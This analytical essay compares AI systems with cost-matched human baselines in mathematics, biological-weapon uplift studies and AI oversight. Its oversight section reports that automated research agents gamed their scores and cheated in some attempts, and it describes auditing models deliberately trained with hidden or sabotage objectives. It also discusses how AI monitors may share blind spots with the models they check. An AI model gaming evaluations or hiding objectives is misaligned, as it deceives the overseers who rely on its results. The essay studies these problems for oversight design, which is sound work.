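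The success rate also depends on who picks the problems. OpenAI solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. It includes the human and AI solutions, with referees' reports on the AI solutions. If the mathematicians had also recorded their hours, the ten problems would come close to a cost-matched test.

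### Does the number of results make up for the missing baseline?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, to AI systems or to people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Because the list is fixed, the problems on it that remain open count as well, so selective announcements cannot explain the result.

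People solved at most 31 of these problems in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. Suppose each of the 32 recent solutions cost as much as Navier–Stokes, $6.5 million. People would have matched AI's cost per solution only if work worldwide on all 100 problems had cost about $6 million a year or less, enough to employ 20 full-time mathematicians. The actual effort must have been greater for problems this well known. On these assumptions, no realistic estimate of human effort would make AI the more expensive option, so the missing baseline doesn't matter much.

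The assumption about AI spending matters more. If AI companies spent $1 billion on the 32 solutions, the threshold rises to about 95 full-time mathematicians, roughly one per problem. The answer is then less obvious, because a problem can be mentioned frequently without many people working on it. Papers often cite a famous conjecture because their own results depend on it. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge settled on November 20 using Anthropic's internal models, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, but its fame doesn't show how many people were trying to prove it in any given year.

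The historical rate may also understate how many problems newly funded mathematicians would solve, since in 2026 they can build on all the earlier work, as the AI systems did. But they would have to become dozens of times as productive to match 32 solutions in six months. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, but djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, they made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

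This argument works only for problems that have attracted a lot of attention. HAWK is a few years old, and many of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October test may never have had a full-time year of human work. Comparing a single result on such a problem with human work would require estimating the hours people had spent on it or paying specialists to attempt similar problems on the same budget.

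## What do uplift studies compare AI users with?

Researchers use uplift studies mainly to find out whether AI would help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological weapons. They pay people to attempt the same tasks with and without AI and can record the hours, which avoids one difficulty with old mathematics problems. The people without AI usually have only the internet. None of the main studies has given them a budget equal to the AI's cost to spend on human help.

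### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to groups, called arms. One arm can use AI and the internet, while the control arm can use only the internet. Everyone gets the same tasks and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. The uplift is the difference between the arms' scores.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Blind scoring keeps graders from favouring the answers they expect to be better. Participants can't be blinded, since they know whether they have a chatbot.

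In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that use skills relevant to producing a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Firewalls then blocked AI for the control arm, including the AI summaries in search results. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them before assessment.

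The main outcome was completing three core tasks. In the AI arm, 5.2% of participants completed them, compared with 6.6% in the control arm, a difference of one person. The AI arm did better on some other measures. For example, 69% of participants with AI succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% without it, and the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier.

This result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

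### The main studies

The first large studies date from early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, play attackers and write plans. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9, and the teams with AI did slightly worse than those without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals on questions about separate stages of the process. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

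Both studies tested models that are now very old, and both covered only information and planning. Walsh (2024) thought the conclusions of both might go further than their results. OpenAI itself warned against relying on statistical significance here. The usual tests guard against false alarms, but missing a real effect may do much more harm when the capability is dangerous.

Anthropic has run similar trials before releasing models and published the results in its model reports. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier uplift studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In the trial Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants drafted plans over up to two days, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release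 the model under stricter safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, with 57 novices and biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4.

METR's 2025 trial of experienced software developers used a variation of the same method to study productivity rather than misuse. Each developer did a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without it. The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

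| Study | Participants | What each arm had | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | Internet, or internet and one of two AI models | Up to 80 hours per person | Plans scored 3.52 without AI and 3.30 with it, out of 9 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Internet, or internet and GPT-4 | Up to 5 hours | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10 |
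| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Internet, or internet and Claude | Up to two days | Average score 25% without AI and 63% with Opus 4 |
| METR, 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Usual tools without AI, or with it | The developers, with tasks assigned at random | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR follow-up, 2026 | 57 developers | Usual tools without AI, or with it | The developers, with tasks assigned at random | Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones |
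| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, or internet and models from three companies | 39 sessions of four hours | 6.6% completed the core tasks without AI and 5.2% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, or internet and several models | Time limits of up to 13 hours | Accuracy about 5% without AI and 17% with it |

These effects can't be ranked directly by size, because a ratio depends heavily on how well the control arm does. If 40% of the control arm succeed, AI can't make success more than 2.5 times as likely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control arm succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8. A harder task or a weaker control arm leaves room for a larger ratio.

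The studies also differ in their tasks, and AI helped far more with answering questions on a computer than with completing work at a laboratory bench. This may be partly because novices can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control arm did, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

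METR's follow-up shows that control arms are becoming harder to maintain. Many developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought this probably made AI look less useful than it was. The uncertainty ranges for the estimates in the table also include no effect.

### Equal hours but different budgets

Most of these studies hold working time equal and let the AI arm cost more. How much more is often unclear. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, leaves uplift studies out of its first version, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

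Hong and colleagues report the range of token use in the laboratory trial, which allows a rough cost estimate. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even at $125 per million, the price of output from Claude Mythos Preview, that comes to $175. The same money would buy 70 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour.

If a novice's time is worth $20 an hour, 156 hours in the laboratory cost $3,120. The control arm's budget was short by less than 6% of that sum, even compared with the heaviest AI user's. Giving both arms equal hours came close to giving them equal budgets, and another nine hours of novice work would probably have changed little.

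Seventy minutes with an expert might have made more of a difference. An experienced biologist could look over a novice's list of materials in a few minutes and spot the kind of mistake that the models made. The trial can't show whether this would have helped, because its rules excluded human advice. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. Hong and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a novice who learns without outside help.

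The difference in spending between the groups matters much more when the AI is an agent. If each AI user had an agent that could spend $10,000, as METR's could on NanoGPT, few people would think equal working time was enough to make the comparison fair.

Matching costs doesn't change the conclusion when AI slows people down. At $150 an hour, a two-hour programming task costs $300. If AI makes the task take 19% longer, it costs $357 even if the AI is free. In METR's follow-up, the returning developers took about 18% less time, which would cut the labor cost to $246. AI would save money if the tokens cost less than $54.

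### An invented trial with a tutor

Suppose a study adds a third arm whose members can't use AI but get tutoring that costs the same. The AI costs $300 per person, so each member of the third arm gets two hours with a tutor at $150 an hour. Each arm has 100 people.

| Arm | Extra cost per person | Success rate | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | $0 | 10% | |
| Internet and AI | $300 | 20% | $3,000 |
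| Internet and tutor | $300 | 30% | $1,500 |

With only the first two arms, the researchers would correctly report that AI doubles the success rate. That is enough for someone who can only choose between using AI and doing without. The third arm shows that novices would have tripled their success rate by spending the same $300 on a person. Without that arm, readers could easily conclude that AI gives novices something they could not otherwise get.

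A university that trains laboratory staff should hire the tutor. If the tutor's pupils had succeeded only 12% of the time, the university would do better to buy the AI. The two-arm study gives the same result in both cases, so the university can't use it to choose between the tutor and the AI.

### What existing studies suggest about human help

A few comparisons in these studies suggest how a third arm might turn out, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

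Zhang and colleagues compared their novices with experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI or help from colleagues. On a virology test, novices scored 5% alone and 28% with AI, while the experts scored 22%. At $150 an hour, half an hour of an expert's time costs $75. A novice who paid an expert $75 to answer each question would have scored slightly lower than one who used AI. But on a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

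An expert tutor can watch what a novice does and correct it, which an expert's own test score doesn't measure. This help probably matters more at a laboratory bench than on a written test. The short time limit also lowered the experts' scores. On the other hand, the novices used AI poorly. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. Novices who learned to rely on the models more would presumably get closer to that score at no extra cost.

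Similarly, in OpenAI's study, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet on two of the five tasks. OpenAI cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because the students were more experienced than it had intended.

The RAND study suggests that the choice of people can matter a great deal. Its three extra teams all had AI and worked on the same scenario. Two had little experience with biology or AI, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was very experienced with AI but not with biology, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Their scores spanned about 4 points, while the average difference between teams with and without AI was 0.22.

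Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of the winning team's plan mainly to careful reading of published research, so the team's skill with AI doesn't seem to explain its score. Its plan also had fewer graders than the others and didn't go through a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Results from three teams can't show what hiring better people would achieve, but they are a good reason to test it.

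Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into writing. They think AI models can describe in words much of what makes a technical project succeed. If so, a tutor would add less than the invented trial suggests.

The laboratory trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded at it. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos of someone else doing the work may replace part of what a tutor provides, and the control arm could already watch them for free.

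### Does the tutor matter for misuse?

An attacker may not be able to hire a tutor at the market wage, as a university can, because most experts would refuse to help with a weapon and some would report the request. Mouton and colleagues quote earlier research which found that the need to avoid the notice of law enforcement "severely hampers" small groups that attempt a large biological attack. Each additional person who knows about the plan increases the risk of detection.

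The effect can reverse the result of the invented trial. Suppose that one expert in 50 would agree to help, one in 20 would report the attacker, and the rest would refuse without reporting anyone. An attacker who keeps asking will find help before being reported only 2 times in 7, or 29% of the time. Even if 30% of those who get a tutor then succeed, the overall success rate is about 9%, which is slightly below the 10% for the internet alone and less than half the 20% for AI.

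Paying more might help. If a large enough payment made one expert in ten willing, the attacker would find help two times in three, and the overall success rate would rise to 20%, the same as with AI. The attacker would have to make that payment and accept a one-in-three chance of being caught, so the $300 wage badly understates what getting human help would take.

AI can refuse or expose an attacker too. One of the two models in the RAND study declined to answer many detailed questions, and the teams that had it went back to search engines. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The laboratory trial used models with their safety filters switched off, so it did not test how well such filters work. A study of misuse should count refusals on both sides of the comparison, so it should test the model in the form that an attacker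 could obtain.

The market wage is a better guide when the help looks innocent. Thousands of students learn ordinary laboratory techniques every year, and their teachers have no reason to suspect them. For those skills, a study arm with a tutor would show fairly well what a novice could buy without AI. The wage is misleading for advice that only someone planning an attack would want.

The case for a third arm therefore depends on the study's purpose. If the question is how much more dangerous AI makes a lone attacker, internet access alone may well be a realistic control. A third arm is still useful for finding out whether AI replaces scarce experts or only saves search time. Access to experts is still a significant barrier if participants do much better with two hours of tutoring than with AI, but if they do no better, that barrier has largely gone for anyone with a good model.

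### The baselines in safety frameworks

AI companies use uplift results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the wording of the baseline in their safety frameworks can affect that decision. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, compared the risk from a model with what people could do using non-AI resources such as search engines or textbooks. The version in force when it released Claude Opus 4 emphasized the attacker's background. Its threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

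OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also describes a novice with some technical background, but its baseline for measuring a model's help is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2024 study had used a looser phrase, "existing resources", by which it meant the internet.

Fixing the baseline's date keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If each new model made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, a company that compared each model only with the last one would see a small increase every time. After ten such increases, the attacker would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The control arms in the biology studies serve a similar purpose to a fixed date because they exclude all AI, not only the newest model.

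A baseline fixed at an earlier date is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. An attacker in 2026 can already use older models, so withholding a new one denies them only the uplift it adds over those models. Comparisons with a fixed date and with existing models are both useful, but they can give very different numbers for the same model.

None of these wordings sets a budget. Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 might include a paid database, but it probably doesn't include a paid expert. A company could therefore report a large uplift without considering whether hiring a person for the same money would have helped as much. Leaving out paid experts is probably right when the attacker is a lone novice, but it fits less well when the attacker has a large budget and a staff.

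### Attackers with different budgets

Security researchers have described attackers' budgets in more detail. RAND (2024) consulted experts to define five categories of attacker for a report on protecting AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories. The last column of the table adds how much expert labour each attacker's entire budget would buy at $150 an hour.

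| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | 7 |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 67 |
| Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 6,700 |
| Leading state-backed group | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 67,000 |
| Top state operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 6.7 million |

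The categories describe attacks on computer systems, so the budgets may not carry over to biology, where an attacker also needs equipment and materials. The criminal category also includes insiders, who may have little money but good access. Still, the table shows how much a single uplift figure leaves out.

The amateur's $1,000 could buy at most seven hours of an expert's time, if an expert agreed to help. The same money would buy 8 million tokens at $125 per million, more than five times what the heaviest user in the laboratory trial needed. If AI is useful for the task at all, it is probably the amateur's best purchase. A study that compares novices who have a chatbot with novices who have only the internet is therefore a reasonable test of this case.

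The leading state-backed group already employs 100 specialists who will not refuse the work or report anyone, so the cost-matched baseline applies with little adjustment, and the control arm should be experts working as a team. Of the studies here, the OpenAI study tested experts, but they worked alone for at most five hours. Mouton and colleagues tested teams, but some members were not specialists.

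The criminal syndicate would need a different human baseline for a cyberattack than for a biological attack, even with the same $1 million. It can pay well and already has ten professionals who are willing to break the law, but their experience is in computer security. It could probably hire more people like them for a cyberattack at close to the market price, but for a biological attack it would have to recruit outside its own circle, with much the same risk of refusal and exposure as a lone attacker.

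Researchers also have to decide whether to count the attacker's own time. One person working for four weeks puts in about 160 hours, worth $24,000 at $150 an hour, which is more than the professional opportunist's $10,000 budget. That budget makes sense only if such attackers work for themselves or value their time at much less. An uplift study that values every hour at a professional's wage would credit AI with large savings for time that the attacker may have been willing to give for nothing.

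## Is AI oversight better than the human review the same money would buy?

Oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do. It includes reviewing an agent's code, auditing a model for hidden aims before release, and judging the answers that developers use in training. Developers now give much of this work to other AI systems because there is too much for people to read.

The human baseline is all the review that the same budget would buy, rather than the work of a single reviewer. If a company's agents write 10,000 documents a week, a test of accuracy on one document doesn't count the errors in documents nobody reads.

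AI oversight is better than human review if it catches more errors for the same money. Each budget has to include the cost of investigating false alarms, as with security reports. How much to spend in total depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

### When does human review overtake AI review?

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a week and make a serious error in 100 of them. A human reviewer who charges $150 an hour takes 20 minutes per task, so each review costs $50, and they catch 90% of the errors in the tasks they read. An AI reviewer costs 50 cents per task, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound tasks. A person then checks each flagged task for $50 and always recognises a real error.

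AI review of everything costs $5,000, and checking the 258 flags costs another $12,900. For that $17,900, the company catches 60 errors. The same money would pay people to read 358 tasks and catch about three errors.

| Budget | Errors caught by people alone | By AI review | By AI review, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,900 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| $100,000 | 18 | 60 | 66 |
| $333,000 | 60 | 60 | 83 |
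| $500,000 | 90 | 60 | 96 |

Human review overtakes AI review at about $333,000, when people can read two-thirds of the tasks. In the last column, the AI reviews every task first, and people spend the remaining money reading tasks it did not flag. This combination does at least as well as either method alone at every budget.

AI review costs about $300 per error caught. After the AI review, 40 errors remain among the 9,742 unflagged tasks, so people have to read about 270 tasks, for $13,500, to catch one more. The company should therefore stop after the AI review if a missed error costs it $5,000, but have people read everything if a missed error costs $50,000.

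More false alarms would make AI review less attractive. If the AI wrongly flagged 20% of the sound tasks, the cost would rise to $107,000, which would pay people to catch 19 errors instead of three. In an extreme case from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which used 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, an AI guard could catch every danger only by raising a false alarm on nearly every safe action. A person would then have to check almost everything, and the money spent on the guard would be wasted.

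The company also has to choose which flags people check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order should depend on how likely an error is, and also on how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and what the check costs. For example, a reviewer can check a slightly suspicious payment before a probable spelling mistake.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. To compare it with paid human reviewers, they had contractors plant subtle bugs in the code, then had CriticGPT and other contractors write critiques of it. Raters compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters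 preferred its critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time.

CriticGPT and the human contractors reviewed the same code, but with unequal time and budgets. Contractors took about 50 minutes per critique, which would cost $42 at $50 an hour. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the best. At about 300 tokens each, the 28 critiques would cost around $1.50 even at the much higher prices of Claude Mythos Preview. Equal budgets would therefore probably have increased CriticGPT's lead over these contractors.

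The $42 might also have paid for a better human reviewer. McAleese and colleagues think some people could certainly have beaten the models, and they found that contractors sometimes lacked knowledge the task required. At $150 an hour, $42 pays for about 17 minutes of a specialist's time, and the study doesn't show what a specialist would find in that time.

The study also comes close to a cost-matched test of assisted reviewers. Some contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, which added less than 4% to the cost if they still took 50 minutes. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

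AI can also direct human reviewers to answers that are more likely to be bad. OpenAI ran CriticGPT, without the step that chooses among 28 candidate critiques, on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second contractors who saw no critique lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of answers rated flawless. If both kinds of check take equally long, reviewers using critiques find four times as many bad answers for the same spending on people.

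The critics did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to hard programming problems. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critics had far less computing power to check the solutions. A reviewer's budget may therefore have to grow with that of the system it checks.

### When AI writes more than people can review

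*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
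|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still commented on about as many pull requests per developer per month, roughly eight in early 2025 and nine in 2026 (the first row multiplied by the third). The number with any human review rose from about 19 to 30, so most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

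The company could probably have afforded more reviews with comments. Keeping the share with written comments at 39% would have required about eight more reviews per developer per month. If each took half an hour at $150 an hour, they would have cost $600, less than the $856 per developer the company was spending each month on one AI coding tool. But they would also have used four hours of each developer's month, and the company wanted those hours for writing code.

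The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is mildly good news for AI review, but the reversal rate is a crude measure, and He and colleagues warn that it misses incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also did not have people and AI review the same changes, so it can't show which catches more errors for the same money.

### Auditing models for hidden aims

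An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in a model, often before release. Researchers can test auditors by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking them to find it. Anthropic gave such a model to four human teams, and three found the objective.

In 2025, Anthropic built an AI agent to attempt the same kind of audit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agent had tools similar to those of the human teams. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time. Techzine reports a success rate of up to 42% in certain cases.

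The difference between 13% and three out of four doesn't show which is the better buy, because these accounts don't give either side's cost. Four people working for three days at $150 an hour would cost $14,400. If an agent run cost $100, the same money would pay for 144 runs. Just 20 independent runs would have a 94% chance of including at least one success. But someone would have to work out which of the 20 reports was right, and that could take much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

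*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a second agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but no human team tried to find the same ten.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it and did not flag the two harmless ones. The test did not include a person or an agent working alone, so it can't show what either contributed. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Paying human teams to audit these models would allow a cost-matched test.

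### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also do the research that improves oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

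Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents cost about $18,000, covering tokens and model training. If the two people worked eight-hour days, their time was worth $16,800 at $150 an hour, so the budgets were almost equal, apparently by coincidence.

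The result strongly favours the agents, but the two groups had different tasks. The people tuned known methods, while the agents started with the people's code and could invent new methods. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and they sometimes raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. If two researchers had to spend another week checking the work, the agents' total cost would rise to $30,000. One of the agents' best methods did not clearly improve a production model when the researchers tried it.

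Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents with 28 experienced safety researchers at training small models out of faults such as deception or flattery. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, had up to eight hours to write down each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. Teams of five agents tried to fix the same faults, and each agent used about $4 of tokens an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

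If each agent also used a $2.50-an-hour chip throughout, 6.4 hours of work by five agents cost about $210. The human ideas cost up to $5,100 per fault, so matching budgets would make the agents' advantage look even larger. But only the agents could test and improve their methods. A test took half an hour on one chip, or $1.25, so a researcher could have run 20 for $25. Because the people couldn't run tests, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' score is exaggerated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results per fault.

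The study also tested whether buying human ideas helps the agents. Thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. On these tasks, a sponsor who already had the agents would have gained nothing by paying up to $1,200 for an idea.

Both studies used problems that a computer can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that much alignment research depends on judgements that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. An agent's low hourly price is less of an advantage on such questions, because experts have to spend time evaluating every answer.

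### Debate and assisted judging

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who can't work out the answer alone can still recognise the better argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, in experiments with 507 participants in total. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help.

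The AI judges were much more accurate than the human judges even before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy then rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human scores are low partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

AI judges are also far cheaper. Each debate had at most 600 words. If a person paid $20 an hour took five minutes to read and judge one, the judgement would cost about $1.70. An AI judge would need perhaps 1,000 tokens, which would cost 2.5 cents at Mythos Preview's input price. On these questions, the AI judge is better value than a human judge at any realistic wage.

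Extra money affected human and AI review differently. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Panels of seven AI judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion among the judges helped only when the panel of seven included different models.

Human judges might also need less time than these experiments suggest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation with *s* basic steps, a judge can decide a suitably designed debate by inspecting at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of it. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The proof assumes the judge reads those bits correctly, which may be too optimistic for questions that can't be reduced to a computation.

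AI can also help human reviewers search documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for court staff who check whether a case meets the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who never responded. The assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that involve searching many documents, with smaller gains on other requirements. At the largest time saving, the same staff budget would cover about 1.5 times as many cases, before accounting for the assistant's cost.

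### Do AI reviewers share the blind spots of the models they check?

Chen and colleagues used AI to check their agents for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases. If the model tends to overlook some kind of cheating, the true number could be higher. Paying people to review each attempt for an hour would have cost about $240,000.

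There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer are especially likely to do so. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25 when they judged the same claims. The correlation may be higher when one model checks another's work, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) says the studies it reviewed had not measured this directly.

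A second AI reviewer would still be useful if its mistakes had a correlation of 0.25 with the first's. In the hypothetical example, the first AI reviewer missed 40 errors. A second one with the same accuracy would catch 24 of them if its mistakes were independent of the first's, and 18 if the correlation were 0.25. Including its false alarms, it would cost at most about $880 per extra error caught, compared with $13,500 for human reviewers.

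The stronger case for human review concerns the 22 errors that both AI reviewers miss. To find one of them, a person would have to read about 480 unflagged tasks, at a cost of $24,000. But if that error has the same cause as ten others, and the company can then find those cheaply, the $24,000 leads to 11 corrections at about $2,200 each. Shared blind spots make such groups of errors more likely, so the average yield of human review understates its value. These errors may also do more harm when developers use AI judgements in training, because a model can learn to repeat whatever its judge consistently approves.

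Measuring how much the AI misses also requires human review. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for splitting a budget between a cheap judge and a more reliable, expensive one to measure average quality. The share of items the expensive judge should check is inversely proportional to the square root of its price relative to the cheap judge's. In the paper's experiments, where both judges were AI models and one cost about 16 times as much, the best share was about 17%. In the invented case, a human review costs 100 times as much as an AI review. If nothing else changed, the rule would have people check about 7% of the tasks, for $35,000. They would catch only two or three errors that the first AI reviewer missed, so the estimate of its miss rate would be rough. Planting known errors, as OpenAI did, is cheaper, but planted errors may differ from the ones models naturally make.

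Studies of scientific peer review suggest dividing the money between human and AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore adds many new, valid points, but replacing the whole panel with AI loses much of the variety. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey at a large AI conference in which 53.9% of respondents found AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

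*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. It proposes using specialised security models for the final check. That should help if the specialised model makes different errors, but a company can find out only by paying people to examine some of the code that both models have approved.

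## How should a cost-matched study be designed and reported?

To work out what a human baseline cost, a reader needs to know how many people took part and how long they worked. Researchers often leave out both. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce visual question-answering tests. Only 49 include a human baseline, and 28 of those don't give the number of participants. Just one states a time limit.

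Kang and colleagues also showed how much such details matter by testing 153 people on questions from ten of these benchmarks. People got 67% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score but only six beat the second. Kang and colleagues point out that missing details don't prove the original studies were careless. But without those details, a reader can't tell which of the two conditions a published score resembles, or what the study would cost to repeat.

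Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found similar gaps in other fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on that review to describe two further problems. Some samples are so small that the human score is unreliable, and researchers sometimes save money by giving people a shortened version of the test.

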